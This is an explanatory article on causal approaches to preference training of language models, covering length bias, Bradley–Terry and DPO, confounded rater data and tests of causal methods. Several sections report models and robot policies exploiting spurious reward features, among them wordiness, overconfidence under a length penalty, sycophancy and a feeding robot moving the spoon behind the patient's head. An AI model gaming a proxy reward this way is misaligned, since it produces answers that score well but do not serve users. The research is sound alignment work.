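# Causal approaches to fine-tuning and aligning language models, compared with preference training

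## How preference training works, and what a causal approach changes

Preference training is the usual way to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that gives useful answers. People or other AI models compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then adjust the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. Causal approaches keep this process but add methods from causal inference, the branch of statistics that distinguishes the causes of an outcome from factors that are only correlated with it.

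Answer length is the standard example of a gap between preference labels and the scores a model learns from them. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three public collections of preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the winner. People judged long answers to general questions in WebGPT, upvotes supplied the labels for a set of Stack Exchange answers, and an automatic procedure labelled a set of dialogues called RLCD. The longer answer won slightly more often than the shorter one, in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the pairs respectively. The researchers then fitted a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, to each collection. Across sets of eight answers to the same prompt, score and length correlated at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. On WebGPT, the reward model agreed with the human label 61.5% of the time, about six points better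 than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

Training a language model to score well then made the bias toward length much worse. Its average WebGPT answer grew from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 53% on Stack Exchange and 27% on RLCD. They also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. Simulated raters preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. The researchers note that the simulated raters may themselves favour length, but a learned reward should still beat a length-only reward by more than two percentage points.

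Other papers found the same pattern. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a reward model trained on a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset scored 4,000 answers from a language model, and the scores rose with length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that ten common reward models all scored GPT-4's detailed answers highest and its concise ones lowest.

The bias no longer always favors longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. It paired a wrong answer first with a correct one of similar length (roughly 170 to 180 words), then with a padded version of the correct one (about 480 words). An older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually picked the padded correct answer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data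 to remove the preference for longer answers, penalized padding so heavily that short wrong answers could beat long correct ones.

### The standard pipeline

The training method in these experiments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. This version starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts and the model trains to predict those answers token by token. Next, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors rank them, and a reward model trains on the rankings. In the last stage, the language model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers without human input, and an algorithm called proximal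 policy optimization (PPO) shifts the language model towards higher scores. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, including Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

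$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to the prompt $x$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their scores, short for $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

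Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons, $y_w$ the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average. The formula has no term for why $y_w$ won. Any property of the text that helps predict the label lowers the loss, and length helps.

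The reinforcement learning stage then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from the supervised stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to answers unlike the reward model's training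 data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential explains a good deal about length. Suppose a reward model has learned nothing from WebGPT except that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry that amounts to a lead of $\log(0.557/0.443)$, or about 0.23 points. Singhal and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04. At that price, if the reference policy was equally likely to write a long answer and a short one, the optimal policy is about 300 times likelier to write the long one. Real training stops far short of the optimum, but the direction is clear.

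Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the last equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and put this into Bradley–Terry. Since only the difference of two rewards counts, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at answer $y$, that is, how many times likelier the policy is to give that answer than the reference policy. Then the loss is

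$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The other symbols mean what they did before. Each training step makes the winner more probable relative to the loser, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The weakness is also the same, because making long answers more probable lowers the loss if winners tend to be long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that policies were wordy after both RLHF and DPO.

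### Seeing length and setting length

Why did the longer answers win? Perhaps raters like bulk. Or perhaps they like thorough answers, and thorough answers take more words. A causal graph makes the difference explicit. It has one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects:

$$\text{length}\;\leftarrow\;\text{thoroughness}\;\rightarrow\;\text{label}\qquad\qquad \text{length}\;\overset{?}{\rightarrow}\;\text{label}$$

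Thoroughness is a causal feature because it influences the label. It also influences length, which makes it a confounder, so length and the label are correlated whether or not the arrow with the question mark exists. If that arrow is missing, length is a spurious feature, one that accompanies quality in the data without determining it. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, give an example of the same problem in image recognition, where a classifier tells sea turtles from tortoises by the blue water in the background, while a marine biologist would look at the feet or shell.

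Some invented numbers show how far the confounder can mislead. Take pairs in which the first answer is the more thorough one half the time. Let the more thorough answer be the longer one in 80% of pairs, and let raters pick the more thorough answer 60% of the time and ignore length completely. Among pairs where the first answer is longer, it wins with probability

$$P(\text{label}\mid\text{long}) = 0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4 = 0.56$$

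That is almost exactly the WebGPT figure, from raters who do not care about length at all.

Now suppose somebody pads the first answer until it is the longer one, whatever its content. This is an intervention: it sets a variable from outside, where before one only observed it. The notation is $do(\text{long})$. Padding does not make an answer more thorough, so the first answer is still the more thorough one in only half the pairs:

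$$P(\text{label}\mid do(\text{long})) = 0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.4 = 0.50$$

*Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the general rule as $P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_t P(Y\mid X,t)\,P(t)$, where $X$ is the treatment (length), $Y$ is the outcome (the label) and $t$ runs over the values of the confounder. The rule weights each value by how common it is overall, while plain observation weights it by how common it is among the long answers, which produced the extra six points.

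Raters who ignored thoroughness and picked the longer answer 56% of the time would produce the same data on lengths and labels, but for them $P(\text{label}\mid do(\text{long}))$ would be 0.56. These data alone therefore cannot determine the effect of length on the label, and every causal method needs further assumptions or other data.

A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as whether a winning answer would still have won if it had been shorter and everything not caused by its length had stayed the same. Nobody can observe this directly, but rewriting the answer can approximate it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model lengthen answers while trying to keep everything else the same, because a simple correlation can mix the effects of several features. The preference models they tested chose the wordier version 60.1% of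 the time. Their example shows how hard it is to change one feature of a text without changing others. The short answer reads "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The long one is padded, but it also recommends thirty minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol, so a rater who chose it might be rewarding the added information.

The right effect of length on a reward model's score is not obviously zero. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate detailed explanations higher, and that some users ask for them. Lamparth and colleagues treat length as affecting quality both directly, because a longer answer can be fuller, and indirectly, through hedging and flattery. On this view, a reward model that ignored length altogether would be wrong too. Its score should change with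 length as much as a good judge's would, which on some prompts is a lot.

### Where the pipeline is correlational

Ordinary preference training combines something close to an experiment with a correlational step. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in the terms of a medical trial: the prompt is the context, the pair of answers is the treatment, and the rater's choice is the outcome. When developers sample both answers from one model, the texts the rater sees for a given prompt are random, so the comparison of whole answers is close to an experiment. But developers don't randomize properties of the answers, such as length and thoroughness, separately. The reward model therefore attributes wins to whichever properties predict the logged labels. This step is correlational, and DPO shares it because it also trains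 on a fixed set of comparisons.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy writes new answers and gets a score for each, so training uses the observed results of the policy's own actions. If adding a paragraph raises the score, training will correctly identify that causal effect. But the score comes from the fitted reward model, not from a person. If that model scores length as though it were quality, PPO will efficiently find longer answers. Developers can correct for this by asking people to judge the new answers. Ouyang and colleagues allowed for that by repeating the comparison and training stages with the current policy, though most of their comparisons still came from the supervised models.

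This is also why a repair can look good on logged answers and fail in training. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the audit distribution, the answers on which developers measure a bias, from the distribution of answers that the policy produces after training. They trained a small Llama model against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Runs without the penalty showed neither change, so the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which the policy shifts from exploiting one spurious feature to exploiting a related one. They also prove that no measurement confined to the audit distribution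 can distinguish a successful repair from such a substitution, even if it includes the true quality of every answer.

Ordinary preference training estimates which answers people prefer in the data at hand. A causal method tries to estimate how their judgment would change if one property of an answer changed, or how they would judge answers from a policy that does not exist yet.

### Three uses of the word "causal"

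The literature uses "causal" in three quite different senses, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Frauen and colleagues separate two of them. Causality can be an input to building a language model, as when developers use causal inference to correct a biased reward, or an output, as when a model answers questions such as whether a drug caused a recovery. They warn that putting causal methods into a training objective does not by itself produce causal reasoning, unless the assumptions needed to identify causes hold. For example, a system trained with a reward model that ignores padding may still confuse correlation with causation in medicine.

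An early survey by Wu and colleagues, from October 2024, shows how easily the two are confused. It sorts causal techniques by stage, from pre-training to evaluation, and its table lists only three for alignment. One is a version of DPO that uses counterfactual prompts. Another, Causal Preference Optimization, treats a text as a treatment and the reader's response as the outcome. The table calls the third "Causal RLHF", but the survey's text describes it as a test of whether language models make causal and moral judgments as people do, which is a study of outputs. Wu and colleagues say such work aims at models that "understand the underlying causal relationships" behind preferences. The two training methods don't require that understanding. They change which texts training favours, and one can judge them on that change.

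The remaining use is purely technical. A causal language model is one that writes from left to right. It computes the probability of an answer as

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}p(y_k\mid y_{<k},x)$$

where $y_k$ is the $k$-th of $n$ tokens and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before it. "Causal" here means only that later tokens cannot influence earlier ones. GPT-3 and the Llama models are causal language models in this sense, whether or not anyone has applied causal inference to them.

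Causal methods, as tools for training, come in at five points:

- The comparisons collected. Developers can rewrite answers so that one property changes and the rest stays put. Bharadwaj and colleagues made losing answers wordier or vaguer and trained reward models to rank them below the winners.
- The reward model. An extra term in its training can discourage scores that depend on a spurious feature. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies such a term to length.
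- The policy objective. Causal Preference Optimization reweights logged texts to estimate how readers would respond to a new policy's answers.
- The prompts and outputs. Counterfactual DPO changes the prompt to obtain a preferred and a rejected answer, with no human rater.
- Supervised fine-tuning. One method in Wu and colleagues' survey generates clinical notes as if a different caregiver had written them, so that a classifier relies less on the writer's style.

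## What preference labels can reveal about causes

All of these methods depend on what comparisons between answers can show about causes. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) studied this question using the potential outcomes framework, which statisticians use to analyse medical trials. They treat a prompt and its two answers, $(X,Y,Y')$, as a treatment that a rater receives. The outcome is the label $L$, which is 1 if the rater prefers $Y$ and 0 if the rater prefers $Y'$.

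Each rater also has a potential outcome $L(x;y,y')$ for every prompt $x$ and every pair of answers $y$ and $y'$, which is the label the rater would give on seeing that comparison. A dataset records this label only for the few comparisons the rater saw. The missing labels matter most, because a policy in training writes answers that nobody has rated. A reward model predicts these labels, and it can be wrong about them even when it fits the recorded ones well.

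### The assumptions

Three assumptions are enough to make the recorded labels a reliable guide to the missing ones:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the rater's potential outcome for the comparison in the record. It fails if, say, the log holds a different version of an answer from the one on the rater's screen.
- Unconfoundedness: the labels people would give are independent of which comparisons they get, or $L(x;y,y')\perp (X,Y,Y')$.
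- Positivity, also called overlap: every comparison has some chance of occurring, or $0<P(X=x,Y=y,Y'=y')<1$.

Together they give

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')]=\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')\mid X=x,Y=y,Y'=y']=\mathbb{E}[L\mid X=x,Y=y,Y'=y']$$

The left side is the share of all raters who would prefer $y$. Unconfoundedness gives the first equality, because it means that the raters who saw this comparison judge it as everyone else would, and positivity ensures that some raters saw it. Consistency gives the second equality. A developer can calculate the right side from the preference labels.

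Under Bradley–Terry, this share $p$ fixes the difference between two rewards:

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')=\sigma^{-1}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 75% of raters prefer the first of two answers, its reward is higher by $\log 3$, or about 1.10 points. The share doesn't determine either reward, because the model uses only the difference between them. Labels can therefore show how strongly raters prefer one answer to another for the same prompt, but not whether either answer is good, or whether a poem written for one prompt is better than a recipe written for another.

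Positivity is hopeless for raw text. Datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and often only one person judges each pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two assumptions about features. Latent sufficiency means that the text affects rewards only through a limited set of features: those of the prompt, $z^X$, such as its topic, and those of each answer in the light of the prompt, $z^T$ and $z'^T$, such as correctness, tone and length. Latent positivity means that every combination of these features has some chance of occurring. With consistency and unconfoundedness, these assumptions give

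$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')]=\mathbb{E}[L\mid Z^X=z^X,\,Z^T=z^T,\,Z'^T=z'^T]$$

so comparisons with the same features can stand in for one that nobody has seen. The prompt's features belong in the formula because they change what raters want. A good summary is more concise than a good story, for example.

Both new assumptions are hard to satisfy. The features must include everything that influences raters and exclude anything merely correlated with it, but nobody has a complete list. A reward model has to learn the features from the same comparisons, and it may learn length or formatting instead. Some combinations of features are also rare, because complete answers are seldom short. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, since data from several settings can sometimes identify causes under weaker ones.

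### When raters write their own prompts

Unconfoundedness often fails when raters write the prompts they judge. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), which surveys how developers collect preference data, notes that crowdworkers did this for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. In a medical example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, experts ask more questions about niche topics and also like detailed answers full of jargon, so expertise is a confounder.

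Some invented numbers show the size of the error. Suppose experts write 90% of the technical prompts and prefer the detailed answer 80% of the time. Lay users write the other 10% and prefer it 30% of the time. In the log, the detailed answer wins at a rate of

$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.3=0.75$$

Now hand out the same prompts at random to a population that is half expert and half lay:

$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3=0.55$$

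The detailed answer's Bradley–Terry lead is 1.10 points in the log and 0.20 points in the population, so a reward model trained on the log overstates the lead more than fivefold. Collecting more of the same data would make the 75% estimate more precise but no less biased. If the log records who is an expert, a developer can estimate the rate within each group and weight the groups by their true shares. A developer who knows how likely each comparison was to enter the log can instead weight each one by the inverse of that probability. Either correction needs some technical prompts from lay users, because otherwise their 30% rate can't be estimated from the data.

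The 75% figure is the right forecast of users' reactions if the same mix of people keeps asking the technical questions. It is misleading if that mix changes, or if developers take it for the view of the whole population.

The link between people and prompts can be useful. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) trained one Llama model on the pooled ratings of 1,500 people and another that also learned a separate set of numbers for each person. When 530 of these people later compared the models blind, the personalised model was only marginally better than the pooled one. The researchers point out that prompts loosely sort users by preference, so a pooled model can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like.

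### Qualities that go together

Overlap can be too thin even without a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers scored from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following and used it to label pairs of answers. They therefore knew what caused every label, but the reward model was trained only on the texts and labels. They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, which differed in how strongly an advantage in truthfulness correlated with an advantage in instruction-following. Then they tested each reward model on new pairs of the same kind and on pairs in which the more truthful answer followed instructions less well.

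| Correlation in training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, correlation reversed | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

The 0.6 column is the most realistic, since the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63. In that column, accuracy falls from 67.8% to 59.7%. The training correlation explains only part of this drop. The gap is almost five points even with no correlation in training, probably because two answers are closer in overall quality when each is better in one respect. The bottom row shows the effect of training more clearly because it covers only the same kind of hard pair. Accuracy there falls by almost seven points as the training correlation rises from 0 to 0.9.

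The cause is a shortage of informative pairs. When one answer is better on both qualities, it wins whatever their relative weight, so only pairs in which the qualities conflict provide information about that weight. If the differences in the two qualities are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the share of conflicting pairs is $\tfrac12-\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is 50% at zero correlation, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. Latent positivity still holds at 0.9, and unlimited data would reveal the right weights, but 15,000 pairs were not enough.

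A second experiment added a confounder. In HH-RLHF, raters judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another, mostly attempts to draw out harmful behaviour, for harmlessness. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had added synthetic labels that score each set by the other set's objective. With these, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the prompt type matched the rater's objective, from half the time (no confounding) to always (the original data). They compared three reward models, all of which receive the objective as an input:

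- The base model is a single network that takes the text and the objective together.
- The multihead model first turns the text into a shared representation, without seeing the objective, and then scores it with a separate output for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the shared representation, and training rewards the representation for defeating that guess. Because objective and prompt type go together in the data, this should strip out the prompt type and keep what matters to raters.

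With $\mathcal{L}_R$ the usual preference loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ the guessing network's error, the adversarial model solves

$$\min_{\theta,w}\max_{\phi}\;\mathcal{L}_R(\theta,w)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta,\phi)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the representation, $w$ for those of the two outputs and $\phi$ for those of the guessing network, while $\lambda$ sets the weight of the adversarial term. The test that matters uses inconsistent examples, in which the prompt is of one type and the objective of the other. Accuracy on these was:

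| Prompts that match the objective in training | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.0% | 56.7% | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| Multihead | 62.9% | 58.6% | 56.3% | 53.8% |
| Adversarial | 63.7% | 61.3% | 58.9% | 53.5% |

When one prompt in five breaks the pattern, the adversarial model gains 4.6 points over the base model. When none does (the 100% condition), all three models score just below 55%, and the adversarial model scores lowest. A causally motivated design can make better use of scarce overlap, but it can't make up for missing overlap. An ordinary held-out test would not reveal this failure, because the adversarial model still scores 68.4% on matching examples in the 100% condition, as high as in any other condition. The experiment also made the task easier by giving the models each rater's objective, which real logs rarely record.

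### Averaging over different raters

Random assignment of prompts would lower the earlier estimate to 55%, but that is not the rate for either group in the example. Experts prefer detail 80% of the time and lay users 30%. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the objective the rater had in mind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends the idea to paid annotators' working conditions and offers a plausible and testable hypothesis that these conditions may systematically shift what annotators reward.

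A reward model that gives each answer one score has to average over hidden context somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}P(a\text{ beats }b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers, and $P(a\text{ beats }b)$ is the share of all judgements that favour $a$ over $b$. An answer's count is its average rate of winning against the answers in $\mathcal{A}$. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between random pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

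A Borda count scores an answer by its average win rate against the other answers, so the preference a reward model learns depends partly on which answers the developers happened to sample. Suppose 60% of raters rank a brief answer first, a detailed one second and a rambling one last, while 40% rank the detailed answer first, the rambling one second and the brief one last. The brief answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The detailed answer beats the brief one only 40% of the time but always beats the rambling one, so it averages 70% and gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the brief answer. If the rambling answer is removed from the dataset, the brief answer gets the highest reward.

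The rule also ignores how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value from reading about it and 20% gain ten. The average user gains 1.2 units, but answers that mention the grant lose four comparisons out of five, so training teaches the model to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but that is far from true in this example.

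Their partial remedy is distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on HH-RLHF, using prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both halves of the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Using the low end of a distributional model's predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement depended on using the low end, since the same distributional model otherwise preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of the prompts.

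Other kinds of labels can provide some of the information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that gives each answer's reward a mean and a spread, and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine either. For example, multiplying all the means and spreads by the same factor does not change which answers the model predicts people will prefer, or how often. Judgements of whether a single answer meets each of two fixed thresholds are enough to determine both.

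### Causes of the label and causes of quality

Suppose a developer met every assumption above. Prompts went to raters at random, all combinations of features occurred, and the reward model learned exactly how each feature changes the label. If the raters like long answers because they are long, this reward model would still favour length, and it would be correct to do so, because length would be a cause of the label:

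$$\text{length}\;\rightarrow\;\text{label}\;\leftarrow\;\text{correctness}\;\rightarrow\;\text{quality}$$

The assumptions make it possible to identify what makes raters choose an answer, but comparisons alone can't show whether the same things make the answer good. Spurious features therefore fall into two kinds that need different treatment. Some predict the label only because they accompany something raters care about, and a good experiment will show that they don't affect the choice themselves. Others do sway raters without making the answer better. A good experiment measures their influence precisely but leaves it in the reward, so discounting it requires a judgement about which causes should count.

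Several findings suggest that the latter kind is common. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people preferred the fine-tuned models to the original, although the fine-tuned models were wordier, more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) and more likely to try to form a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in a short test but may suffer from them over time. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic method to find which features of answers predict the labels in several datasets. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, which the raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked. Users of LMArena, a public site for comparing models, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples and report a 37% gain in safety with no loss of general performance.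 Nothing suggests that the original votes misrecorded what users wanted, but the relabelling overruled them on the view that a wish for toxic content should not shape the model.

One reply is that this judgement need not be arbitrary, because outside evidence of quality can inform it. Mathematics problems have known solutions, experts can check medical advice, and a developer can ask users a month later whether an answer helped. Developers can use such evidence for a sample of answers to estimate how much length adds to quality and how much it adds to the label, then discount only the difference. This is better than removing the whole effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two ways of weakening the link between reward and length each lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer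 answer.

The reply is good where answers have checkable results, but weaker for questions about grief or politics, where the outside measure is likely to be another person's opinion, which has its own causes. Someone also has to choose the measure, and that choice can involve a value judgement, such as preferring a user's verdict after a month to the same user's immediate verdict. Still, evidence makes that judgement easier to examine. It is easier to debate and test whether a measure is a fair stand-in for quality than to debate whether length "should" count.

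Even perfect labels would not remove every unwanted trait. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Kirk and colleagues saw a clearer increase, but they used different preference data and a model that had already had one round of preference training. The labels' contribution to sycophancy evidently varies, and correcting the labels can only undo that contribution.

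### Collecting more informative comparisons

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that changing the reward model has limited benefits and that developers should collect different data. Their standard for comparison is a randomised experiment that assigns prompts and answers to a representative group of raters. Current practice is often far from this. On *compar:IA* (2026), a French government site where the public compares models, users write their own prompts, and its developers acknowledge that this makes it hard to separate the effect of an answer's style from genuine preference.

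Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, came closer to the benchmark. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and showed each person 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60, so the prompts people saw didn't depend on who they were. For their public dataset, Community Alignment, they mixed fixed prompts with prompts that annotators wrote themselves. Fixed prompts let researchers compare how different people judge the same answers (at least ten annotators judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts), while people's own prompts are closer to real use. A purely random design would lose that realism, because lay raters would have to judge answers to questions they might never ask.

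Random prompts don't ensure overlap among the answers, however, and raters can't reveal a preference for a kind of answer they never see. Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt from each of 21 language models. Averaged across models, only 15% of these sets had an answer that expressed traditional values, and only 30% had one that stressed economic and physical security. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. To test the effect on training, they had GPT-4o choose winners according to a given value and then fine-tuned models on its choices. Models tuned on ordinary samples beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, while those tuned on deliberately varied samples won about 70 to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged these contests, so the result shows what training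 can learn from the data, not what people think of the models.

Asking raters for reasons is another remedy, and annotators explained their choices in 44% of the Community Alignment comparisons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, show how training might use such explanations, though with simulated robots and not language models. In their task a robot should handle the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube always has the same colour. Size and colour therefore explain the labels equally well. Each label comes with a reason, "the cube is larger", which a language encoder turns into a vector $\psi$. The method splits the representation $\phi$ of a robot's movements into a part along that vector and a remainder:

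$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel$$

Training then makes the part along $\psi$ account for the preference and pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both scores. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours in a picking task, an ordinary reward model chose correctly 54% of the time and the new method 82%. The new method reached 78% when only a quarter of the pairs came with reasons. In a version with camera images, the ordinary model scored 17%, far below chance, because it relied on colour, and the new method scored 71%.

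These reasons were synthetic and always true, but reasons given by human raters may be incomplete or inaccurate. A rater who preferred a response because it was longer could sincerely write that it was "more thorough". Explanations are therefore evidence of what caused a label, but not proof.

Targeted comparisons test causes directly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest generating pairs of answers that differ in a single feature, concentrating on features for which the reward model's uncertainty is highest. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to pairs of equally good answers, choosing those that most reduce reliance on spurious features. Such comparisons supply conflicts between qualities that ordinary samples lack, so a few can be as useful as many random pairs. However, they depend on a language model that can change one property of a text without changing the others.

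## Why spurious features survive more data, and training on tied answers

Collecting more ordinary comparisons would be simpler than designing special ones, but it often leaves a spurious feature in place. An early systematic study came from robotics. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated tasks. Each model saw 52,326 pairs of robot movements, which the researchers labelled with the task's true reward. The reward models then did well on new pairs, but the policies trained on them did badly:

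| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Policy's success with learned reward | Policy's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these poor policies above the good ones, so reinforcement learning was not at fault. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning moved the joints at speeds absent from that data. The feeding robot tried to move the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Almost every training movement had approached from the front, so the reward model had learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance.

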